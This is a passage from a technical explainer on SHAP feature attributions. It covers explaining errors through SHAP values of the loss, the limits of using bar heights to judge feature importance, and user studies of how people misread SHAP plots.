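Counting each kind of mistake separately matters when one class is rare. Dhara and Sheth's network was 94% accurate, but a program that called every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate on the same test set. The network missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it labeled toxic were harmless.

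An error rate can also mislead because of how the cases were chosen. Ghosh reports false-positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7% for the two news networks, but these are the shares of false positives in the samples chosen for explanation (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The accuracy, precision and recall in the same paper imply that the networks flagged about 8% and 3% of the unbiased sentences as biased.

The spread across retrained models can show that a prediction for a single case may be unreliable, even without the case's label, but it does not reveal mistakes that all the models share. Spam filters trained on resampled mail would probably all give the new colleague's message a high score, because they would all have learned that strangers' long messages are often spam, so someone has to read the message to find the error.

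### SHAP applied to the loss

SHAP can explain a classifier's error once the true label is known. The loss replaces the log-odds as the quantity to divide up. For the new colleague's message, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss for the case. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The filter gave "not spam" a probability of 0.26, so the loss is 1.36. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.
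2. Define a new value function. For each coalition, fill in the unknown features from the background as before, but compute the loss of each resulting message instead of its log-odds. Keep the label "not spam" throughout, and average the losses.
3. Apply the Shapley formula to these averages. The results add up to the loss of this message minus the average loss when nothing about it is known.

The table compares the ordinary SHAP values with the SHAP values of the loss. The last column shows what the loss values would have been if the same message had been spam.

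| | Log-odds | Loss, message is genuine | Loss, message is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −2.0 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| *unknown* | +1 | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| length | +2 | +0.76 | −1.24 |
| *link* | +0.1 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| *executable* | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Output or loss | 1.07 | 1.36 | 0.29 |

A positive value now means that the feature made the prediction for this message worse, and a negative value means that the feature improved it. The sender and length of this genuine message made the prediction worse, but they would have improved it if the message had been spam. A value near zero means that the feature made little difference to the error.

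In every row, the log-odds value equals the loss value for a genuine message minus the loss value for spam. With log-loss, the loss for one label minus the loss for the other is exactly the log-odds, and by linearity the same holds for the SHAP values. An ordinary SHAP value is therefore the difference between a feature's effect on the error under one label and its effect under the other, and it does not depend on which label is true.

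According to SHAP's documentation, the base value of the loss depends on the label, so two cases in the same plot can have different base values. The "log_loss" option in SHAP's tree explainer works only with the interventional rule. The user has to pass in the labels along with the cases, according to SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*.

Lundberg and colleagues used loss values to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, with squared error as the loss. They trained it on the first year of data from two hospitals and ran it on the next three years as if it were in daily use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not visibly change because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the loss values for the room 6 feature moved from negative to positive at that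 point.

The same plots also revealed problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. The general anaesthesia feature's contribution to the model's error jumped for a short time, and the researchers traced this to a broken link in one hospital's record system that had left a field blank. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, reduced the error at first but increased it by the end, because new catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure shorter than in the training data.

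A hospital learns the true length of a procedure on the same day, so it can compute loss values almost immediately, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For cases like the bank's, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the distribution of ordinary attributions, which need no labels. A shift in that distribution shows that the model is treating new cases differently from old ones, but no one can tell whether its predictions have become worse until the labels arrive.

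## Whether bar height shows how useful a feature is

The calculation of ordinary SHAP values doesn't use true labels, so the bars that average their absolute values cannot measure accuracy. People still use the bars to choose features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent papers, on subjects from drinking water to dementia, that rank features by mean absolute SHAP value. Most of these papers use the top of the ranking to decide what to study further. Dropping the features at the bottom is riskier, because it assumes that a short bar means a useless feature.

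### Use, accuracy and information

A feature can be useful in different senses. The model may use it, meaning that changing the feature's value changes the output for at least one combination of the other features. Accuracy may depend on it, meaning that the best possible model without it makes more errors. Or it may carry information about the label, meaning that the label's probabilities differ between the feature's values. Raskutti and colleagues define each sense formally and give examples of features that are useful in one sense but not another.

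The spam filter shows how far a feature's bar height can differ from its effect on accuracy. If the filter's probabilities are exactly right, it labels about 84% of messages correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The table compares each feature's bar height with how much accuracy would drop if the filter were replaced by the best possible classifier without that feature.

| Feature | Bar (log-odds) | Accuracy lost without it (percentage points) |
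|---|---|---|
| *unknown* | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| length | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| *link* | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| *executable* | 0.06 | 0.35 |

Removing the sender lowers accuracy as much as removing the length, although their bars differ. A message without a program reaches a probability of 0.5 only if it comes from a stranger and is very short or very long, so removing either feature eliminates nearly all detections of such messages. *Executable* has a shorter bar than *link*, but removing it lowers accuracy more than ten times as much, because a program changes the label of most messages that carry one.

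*New domain*, which the filter receives but ignores, has a bar of 0 in interventional SHAP. It still carries information, since 25% of messages from new domains are spam, compared with 12% of the rest. The filter loses nothing by ignoring it, because the domain adds nothing once the sender is known. But if the sender feature became unavailable, a new classifier could use the domain instead, and accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points rather than 2.1.

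Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's effect on the best achievable error agrees with the information it adds beyond the other features, provided that the type of model can represent the true relation and the error measure penalises every wrong probability, as log-loss does. Accuracy doesn't penalise every wrong probability, so *link* can carry information and hardly affect accuracy.

A rigid model can also need a feature that carries no extra information. A logistic regression trained on *z* and *z*² loses accuracy if *z*² is removed, even though *z*² can be calculated from *z*, because the regression can't square its inputs.

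### A bar of zero for a feature the model uses

A SHAP value of 0 for one case can result from contributions that cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can happen for every case in the data, which makes the bar exactly 0. In their example, all the data lie on a ring when the two features are plotted against each other. The model's output changes with feature 1, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 everywhere on the ring.

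This is possible because interventional SHAP combines feature 1 from one case with feature 2 from another. Many of these combinations fall inside or outside the ring, where there are no data. The model's outputs there don't affect any real prediction but do affect the SHAP values, and suitable outputs can bring the feature's SHAP values close to zero.

A smaller example shows the arithmetic. Suppose half of all mail is newsletters, which are always of medium size. The other half is personal mail, which is short or long equally often. A model has two features, size and type, and gives these log-odds:

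| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | −1 | 0 (never occurs) | +1 |
| Newsletter | +3 (never occurs) | 0 | −3 (never occurs) |

The base value is 0. For a short personal message, if size becomes known first, the expected output becomes the average of −1 and +3, which is 1, so size contributes +1. If type becomes known first, the expected output stays at 0, and size then lowers it to −1, so size contributes −1. The two contributions average 0. For long messages the signs are reversed, and for newsletters every contribution is 0.

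Size therefore has a bar of 0, and type has a bar of 0.5. But the messages scoring −1 and those scoring +1 are all personal, so only size separates them. Dropping size because of its bar would remove the only distinction the model makes within personal mail.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the ring example with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required the SHAP values of feature 1 to be 0 on the data and maximized the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in feature 1. Because they constructed the example, it proves that a feature with a zero bar can still affect the model's output, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Nothing in ordinary training pushes the model toward such outputs where there are no data, though little prevents them.

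### Shuffling the columns first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by looking at SHAP values beyond the real cases, across what is called the extended support. This is the set of all combinations of feature values that each occur somewhere in the data, even if they never occur together. In the mail example, it contains all six cells of the table, including the three that never occur. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 throughout the extended support exactly when the model ignores that feature there.

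One direction is easy, since a feature that the model ignores never changes an expected output, so its SHAP value is always 0. For the other direction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the SHAP value as a difference, *A* − *B*. *A* is a weighted average of the expected outputs for coalitions that contain the feature, and *B* is the same average for coalitions without it. If the SHAP value is always 0, then *A* equals *B* everywhere. *B* cannot vary with the feature, so *A* cannot either. The difficult step is to show that the model itself then cannot vary with the feature, which they do using the theory of Lie algebras.

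In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately and uses the shuffled table as both the background and the cases to average over. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the features no longer depend on one another. In the mail example, one-eighth of the shuffled rows are short newsletters, for which size has a SHAP value of +2, and another eighth are long newsletters, for which it has a value of −2. The bar for size rises from 0 to 0.5.

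Real bars are rarely exactly 0, so a second theorem covers small ones. It applies to a model with *d* features whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. If a feature's bar over the shuffled data is at most ε, there is a function *g* that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

$$E^*\left[(f(X) - g(X))^2\right] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where *E*\* is the average over the shuffled distribution. KernelSHAP has a similar guarantee with an added error term, and it holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

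The bound is loose. With 20 features and a bar of 0.001, it allows a mean squared difference of 0.4, but even a constant output of 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25. To guarantee a mean squared difference below 0.01, the bar would have to be at most 0.000025.

Real cases can also be rare in the shuffled data. If two columns are identical and have 100 equally common values, their values match in every real row but in only 1% of shuffled rows. A substitute model could then have a mean squared difference of only about 0.01 over the shuffled data and still be badly wrong on every real case.

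The guarantee also concerns the model's outputs, not its accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for discarding features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP to do this.

### Two copies of one feature

Shared credit is a more common problem than hidden features. Suppose a data set contains the same column twice, as *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its value is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The models

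$$f = 2x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = x_1 + x_2$$

give the same output for every case in the data. In interventional SHAP, the first model has bars of 1 and 0, and the second has two bars of 0.5. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same outputs as well. With *f* = 10*x*₁ − 8*x*₂, the bars are 5 and 4.

Dropping either column and retraining would not reduce performance, whatever the bar heights, but dropping both would remove all the information. In the first model, the feature with a bar of 1 is therefore dispensable, because the feature with a bar of 0 could replace it completely. Conditional SHAP gives both columns a bar of 0.5 for all of these models, so the bars no longer depend on the weights, but they still don't show that one column is enough.

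The training algorithm determines how the model divides its use of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares several algorithms. Lasso regression, which sets small weights to 0, tends to keep one feature of a correlated group and discard the others. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so a feature that gets the first split leaves less for its near-copies to explain. The trees of a random forest grow independently, so the credit evens out across correlated features as more trees are added.

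For boosting, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the favoured feature and that of another feature whose correlation with it is ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3. Boosting favoured one feature much less than this in the paper's simulations, where the number of splits differed by a factor of 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3.

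### An impossibility result for correlated features

The main theorem of the same paper is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever it has the longer bar in the model being explained. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

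The theorem assumes that, for any two features *A* and *B* in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which *A* has the longer bar and another in which *B* does. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say *A*. If the ranking is also stable, it puts *A* first even for the model in which *B* has the longer bar, so it is not faithful to that model. A computer has checked the proof.

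How much the theorem matters in practice depends on when its assumption holds. The paper derives the assumption from symmetry. If swapping two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training algorithm is random with no built-in preference for either, each feature is equally likely to rank higher. Exact copies meet these conditions, but most correlated features in real data differ at least slightly in how well they predict the label.

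Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make two features swap places. The two tumour measurements that kept swapping in the breast cancer data were nearly equal in importance as well as highly correlated. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2% of comparisons between models. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, two features with equal effects on the outcome swapped in 53% of comparisons, but features whose effects differed by 0.2 did not swap. The paper's results conflict at a correlation of 0.9, where features with the same difference of 0.2 swapped in 48% of comparisons in one simulation and in none in another.

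Some of the instability in the breast cancer data came from giving each model its own split into training and test data. With separate splits, 162 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. When all 50 models used the same split, the number fell to 102.

The paper's remedy is to average the bars over many independently trained models and to report a tie when the averages are too close to rank. This makes the ranking more stable but leaves some pairs of features unordered. It can also take many models. For the two tumour measurements, averages over five models gave conflicting orders 44% of the time, hardly less often than single models, and averages over 25 did so 30% of the time. The paper reports no conflicts between averages over 50 models, but it trained only 50 for this data set, so those averages may all have contained the same models.

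Bars averaged across training runs show what the training procedure tends to produce, which is relevant to someone studying the subject matter. They may not match the bars for the one model that a bank or hospital uses. An auditor of that model needs the bars computed from it, along with a warning that another training run might reverse the order of some features.

The paper suggests finding unreliable pairs by training at least five models and dividing the average difference between two bars by its standard error, with a result above 1.96 taken as a sign that the ranking is stable. That cut-off is too lenient for judging a single model's ranking. With five models, a result of 1.96 means the average difference is 0.88 standard deviations, so a new model would still reverse the order about 19% of the time.

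### A long bar for a column without information

Long bars can also mislead, as González (2026) shows in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*. A neoantigen is a peptide (a protein fragment) that a tumour displays because of a mutation. Some personalised cancer vaccines contain neoantigens chosen to provoke an immune response, so researchers want to predict which ones will. The data set has 199 peptides, of which 129 provoked a response and 70 did not.

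González trained 12 families of classifier on seven features, including the gene that the peptide comes from and the HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell's surface. The data contain 31 alleles and 173 genes, so most genes occur only once.

Whether the gene or the HLA allele ranked higher depended on the kind of model. In five families (three linear models, a neural network and a support vector machine), all of which give each gene its own weight, the gene accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total mean absolute SHAP value and the allele for 8.4% to 14.3%. In the six tree-based families, the gene accounted for at most 3.7% and the allele for 36.9% to 59.7%.

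González then retrained all 12 families on different sets of features. The table shows their mean balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a classifier labels correctly, averaged across the classes. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Features | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.719 |
| All except the gene | 0.714 |
| HLA allele only | 0.686 |
| All except the gene and the allele | 0.629 |

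Removing the gene made little difference on average, and six of the 12 model families scored higher without it. The score fell most for linear discriminant analysis, the model in which the gene had the largest share, from 0.760 to 0.713. But that model's score varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 0.100, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Removing the allele as well lowered the score of every family.

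The gene feature got a long bar because the models had memorised peptides' outcomes. With 173 genes and 199 peptides, a single peptide usually determines a gene's weight, so the weight can encode that peptide's outcome. González computed the SHAP values on models trained on all 199 peptides, so every bar included the peptides used to fit the weights. If a new peptide comes from a gene absent from the training data, the models have no weight for that gene.

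A control experiment supports this explanation. González shuffled the gene labels among the peptides, which kept the number of genes but removed any link with the outcome, then retrained the models and recomputed the SHAP values. In four of the five model families, the real column's share was 0.98 to 1.04 times the shuffled column's average share. The ratio was 1.45 for the support vector machine, but González draws no conclusion from it because the results of its shuffled runs were implausibly similar.

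The control shuffled the HLA allele and the tumour type at the same time as the gene. Since the shares add up to 100%, removing the information in the other two columns may have raised the gene's share. Shuffling one column at a time would avoid this. The control also can't show that a feature is useless. In the linear discriminant model, the allele did no better than its shuffled version, yet removing the allele as well as the gene lowered that model's score from 0.713 to 0.649.

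The linear models did rely on the gene, much as the Titanic forest relied on the passenger ID, and the bars correctly showed this. González is therefore too harsh in describing these results as a failure of SHAP.

### Ablation, permutation importance and SAGE

Three other measures use true labels. Ablation removes a feature, retrains the model and records how much the error rises. Raskutti and colleagues write the ideal version as

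$$\Delta_j = R^*_{-j} - R^*$$

where *R*\* is the lowest expected error that a given type of model can reach with all the features, and the other term is the lowest it can reach without feature *j*. Permutation importance keeps the model as it is, shuffles one column of the test data and records the rise in error. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the model's average loss, and so gives a summary for a whole data set of the loss values that the previous section computed for one message.

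The two identical columns show how they differ. Suppose the outcome is the number 2*x*₁, which both formulas predict perfectly. A model that knows neither column always predicts 1 and has an average squared error of 1. SAGE fills in unknown features from the background here, as interventional SHAP does.

| Measure | *f* = 2*x*₁: values for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂: values for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
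|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SAGE | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Ablation, one column at a time | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Ablation, both columns together | 1 | 1 |

Permutation importance and SAGE depend on the formula the model happened to learn, just as the bars do. Only ablation shows that either of two redundant columns can go, and it shows that one of them must stay only if the analyst also removes both. On simulated data with pairs of near-copies, Raskutti and colleagues found that ablation scored all the useful features about as low as pure noise. An analyst who removed every feature that looked unnecessary on its own would have discarded all the information.

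SAGE can also credit a feature that the model could do without. Suppose *X*₁ influences *X*₂, which influences *X*₃, and only *X*₃ directly affects the outcome. Once *X*₃ is known, *X*₁ adds nothing. But SAGE averages a feature's contribution over coalitions of features, including those without *X*₃, where *X*₁ helps, so *X*₁ gets a positive value. On simulated chains like this, SAGE gave more credit to dispensable features than any other method Raskutti and colleagues tested.

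Permutation importance takes little compute because it needs no retraining. In the mail example, it detects size even though the SHAP bar for size is 0. If the true outcomes equal the model's outputs, shuffling size raises the squared error from 0 to 3. But part of that rise comes from the short and long newsletters that shuffling creates, which never occur in reality. Ablation gives an increase of 0.5, because the best model without size predicts 0 for all mail.

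Switching from SHAP to permutation importance does not make rankings more stable either. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, when features in the breast cancer data were ranked by permutation importance, 91% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between models, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP.

Ablation is the most direct evidence for deciding whether to drop a feature, because it measures how performance changes without that feature. However, it requires training a new model for every feature or group of features, and variation between training runs can hide small effects. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, ablation missed features that mattered only through interactions, because the retrained models had not learned the interactions well enough.

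### Testing a feature before dropping it

SHAP bars can suggest which features to test first, and computing them on shuffled columns gives some protection against hidden features. The test itself needs labelled cases and retraining:

1. Choose the measure of performance and the largest loss that would be acceptable. If rare cases matter, measure performance on them separately. In 1,000 test messages, losing *executable* would change only about six labels, which would hardly affect overall accuracy.
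2. Look for features that could stand in for the one under test. *The Attribution Impossibility* starts with correlations above 0.5, but the correlation between *z* and *z*² in the spam filter is 0. Training a small model to predict the feature from the others finds more of these relations.
3. Remove the feature and retrain, repeating any tuning of the model's settings. Do this on several splits of the data, and compare the models with and without the feature on the same held-out cases each time.
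4. Remove the feature together with its possible substitutes. If this hurts performance but removing the feature alone does not, at least one member of the group has to stay.
5. Compare the average loss in performance with its variation between splits and training runs. If the variation is larger than the acceptable loss, the test can't settle the question without more data.
6. After choosing all the features to drop, remove them together and test the final model on cases that played no part in the choice.

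## How well people understand SHAP explanations

The calculation behind a SHAP plot determines how to read it correctly, but experiments are needed to find out how people actually read it. In three of the six studies below, readers saw SHAP values only for single cases. The other three also showed a global SHAP plot, which summarises many cases. There is little evidence on bar plots, and none of the six studies clearly tested a beeswarm plot.

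### Explanations of single cases

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people check a classifier's alerts, such as transactions flagged as fraud. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted that particular people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw five features, the model's confidence in that prediction and its average confidence. They judged ten people on this information, then the same ten again with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not significant, and the sample was large enough to rule out a real difference of five percentage points or more.

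The students had already answered once before they saw the SHAP values, so some may have kept their first answer. The second experiment avoided this by showing each participant half of the cases with SHAP values and half without. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, judged predictions, based on 13 features, about who would pass a mathematics course. Again there was no significant gain, but the estimate was very imprecise. It was compatible with anything from SHAP halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so this experiment adds little to the first.

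In written reflections on the first experiment, the students relied mainly on the feature values and then on the model's confidence score. Weerts and colleagues find the reliance on confidence scores alarming because these scores are often poorly calibrated, but it is sensible with a calibrated classifier. The students' use of the SHAP values is more worrying, because they took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct. An explanation can look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong, as it does for the spam filter's label on the new colleague's message.

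*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to cases near it. The 46 participants had technical backgrounds, but 34 had no experience with such methods. In the study, 22 of the participants used SHAP. A neural network sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes because people in a trial run had answered from what they knew about crime rates instead of from the plots.

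Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes, then answered four questions about each of two new homes, such as how one feature's value affected the probability of "low price". A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1 point and "I do not know" scored 0. SHAP users averaged 8.18 points on a home that the network classified confidently and 5.55 on one near the decision boundary, where a small change could alter the class. This drop is slightly smaller than the 3-point difference between a right and a wrong answer. LIME users showed no such drop.

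This result comes from only one home of each kind, and everyone answered questions about the confident case first, so something else about the second home could explain the lower scores. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Of the 20 asked, 15 thought the first home was harder, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

Scores on a later task improved after participants saw explanations of misclassified homes and of homes near the boundary. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the questions and test homes were the same as before.

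*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 49 lay readers. They saw a patient's predicted risk of heart disease with a bulleted list of features taken from SHAP, without a plot, and marked the features they thought the model had used. They got 12% of the features wrong, compared with 7% when they read the decision tree's rule for a patient in words. The difference was not significant, and everyone saw the SHAP version first.

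### Global plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, ran the largest of the six studies. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model of census incomes and then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some participants used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model. Others used a generalised additive model, the same type of model as the spam filter, with plots of its curves. Everyone saw a global plot, plots for single features and explanations of single cases. The written description of the global SHAP plot fits either a bar plot or a beeswarm plot.

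The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything odd about this, although the group rated its confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that the result matched SHAP's, and concluded "All's good!" The test would have matched anyway, because it used the same faulty data as the model.

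Survey participants described in their own words what the score axis of each plot meant. The percentages combine SHAP users with users of the additive model.

| Description of the score axis | Global plot | Single-feature plot | Single-case plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 1.9% | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 48.2% | 43% | 23.4% |
| Showed no understanding | 48% | 47.6% | 54.6% |

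This test is strict, since someone who writes only "SHAP value" may know more than that. But the people in the last row often mistook the scores for the true labels or the model's predictions. The figures for SHAP alone may be worse, because users of the additive model did better on the multiple-choice questions about the plots.

About half of the survey participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real plots. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, so the over-trust that Kaur and colleagues describe comes at least partly from a lack of training.

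In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 23 data scientists an XGBoost model of Titanic survival, a SHAP bar plot, and several plots of single features and single cases. On ten multiple-choice questions, the 11 novices averaged 80.9% and the 12 experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question, and chance could easily produce it in groups this small. The scores also don't measure understanding of the bar plot alone, because the questions covered all the plots and participants could answer them by analysing the data themselves.

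Novices studied each plot closely, preferred the bar plots and usually accepted what they saw. Experts skimmed, and some called bar plots "too simplistic". Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two told these apart correctly. A SHAP plot that shows a model relying on a few strange cases may describe the model accurately.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025) asked legal experts about a bank's model that rejects loan applications. Nine experts filled in a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts saw a global plot, apparently SHAP's stacked bar plot with one colour for each of the two classes. They generally found it hard to understand and of little use to a customer who wants to contest a decision.

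State and colleagues also report that participants considered the global plot misleading. They support this with one expert's "hunch" that the plot was misleading because moving money from savings to a checking account doesn't improve the chance of getting credit. A stacked bar plot doesn't show direction or recommend moving money. The expert may have read advice into it, or worried that customers would. The questionnaire included a direct question about whether anything was "confusing or misleading" but no questions with right answers, so the study measured opinions of the plot, not how well people read it.

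### How readers take near-zero values

None of the six studies reports a question about what a value near zero means. A few of their results bear on it indirectly.

In Jalali and colleagues' study, eight SHAP users said the plots' changing scales had led them to mistake tiny values for large ones. The software stretches the bars for each case to fill the available space, so a case whose largest SHAP value is 0.01 can have bars as long as one whose largest is 0.4. Jalali and colleagues recommend using the same scale for every case.

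Showing people a feature's SHAP value may also draw their attention to the feature, even when the value is small. In the second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, one student's paid mathematics classes had a SHAP value of −0.01, when the largest values in the data were typically around 0.1. Four of the 16 people who saw the SHAP values mentioned the classes in their reasoning, compared with one of the 28 who did not see them. This is weak evidence, because the counts are small and the researchers had picked out the terms with the largest differences.

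The bulleted list in the study by Sivaprasad and colleagues contained only features with SHAP values above 0, and the scoring treated all the others as unimportant. A feature that strongly lowered a patient's risk therefore counted the same as one that had no effect. For a message that contains a link and comes from a known sender, such a list would include the link, at +0.1, and leave out the sender, at −1.

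Duplicated features are a common reason for short bars. The data in Kaur and colleagues' study contained education twice, in different forms, and only three of the 11 data scientists noticed a problem. The others might have underrated education if they judged each copy by its own bar, but the researchers did not test that.

An easy, direct test would be to show readers the spam filter's beeswarm plot and ask whether the filter would work as well without *executable*, and whether a message whose SHAP values are all small has an uncertain label. Until somebody does this, we can reasonably suspect, but not know, that readers take "near zero" to mean "useless". The papers that choose features by bar height suggest that researchers hold a version of this belief, but they don't show how common it is.

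### Other misreadings, documented and suspected

Individual participants' remarks show a few more errors, but not how often they occur. One of Naqvi and colleagues' experts was unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was "actually a slope". It is not a slope; in the spam filter, for example, the slope for a link is 0.2, while its SHAP value is +0.1 or −0.1. A novice in the same study recalled from a plot that men were more likely to survive the Titanic than women, which is almost certainly backwards. Another attributed the effect of passenger class to safer surroundings and more lifeboats. That may be true, but the plot shows only how the model's output varies with class.

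The plots' appearance suggests that readers might make other mistakes, such as taking a feature's share of the total bar length for its share of the accuracy, or assuming that red dots in a beeswarm plot always raise the output. Enouen and Liu's objection to the colours is also based on how the plots look. It is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

### Wording in clinical papers

Researchers who publish SHAP plots sometimes word their claims more strongly than the values support. In *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, Türkegün Şengül and Nemutlu Samur (2026) trained XGBoost models on data from 333 older adults to distinguish people with very mild or mild dementia from those without. They write in their introduction that SHAP "eliminates the black box problem" and helps produce predictions that health professionals can easily understand.

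SHAP actually shows how much each feature moved the model's output for a person away from the average output, but it doesn't reveal the model's rules. Kaur and colleagues' survey also casts doubt on the claim that SHAP is easy to understand, because few people with machine-learning experience could describe the score axis accurately.

The abstract of the same paper is more carefully worded and names tau and cystatin C, two proteins in the fluid around the brain, as the most influential features for the classification. SHAP values can support that if "influential" refers to the model. Calling tau a "risk factor" on the same evidence would add a claim about disease. The model also classifies people by their present condition, so its output isn't a risk of future dementia.

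Han and colleagues go further in their heart-failure paper, treating positive SHAP values as predictions of heart failure and zero crossings as clinical thresholds. Their results show why "protective effect" is a dangerous phrase. In that model, diastolic blood pressure had SHAP values above 0 only for readings below 88 mmHg. A caption writer who equated negative values with protection would have to say that a diastolic pressure of 88 or more protects against heart failure, although high blood pressure is a well-known cause of it. Older people often have lower diastolic pressure because their arteries have stiffened, so the model may have used low readings as a sign of age or illness. An accurate caption would read:

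> Diastolic readings of 88 mmHg or more generally lowered the model's output relative to its average over the background data. This does not show that raising a patient's blood pressure would lower their risk of heart failure.
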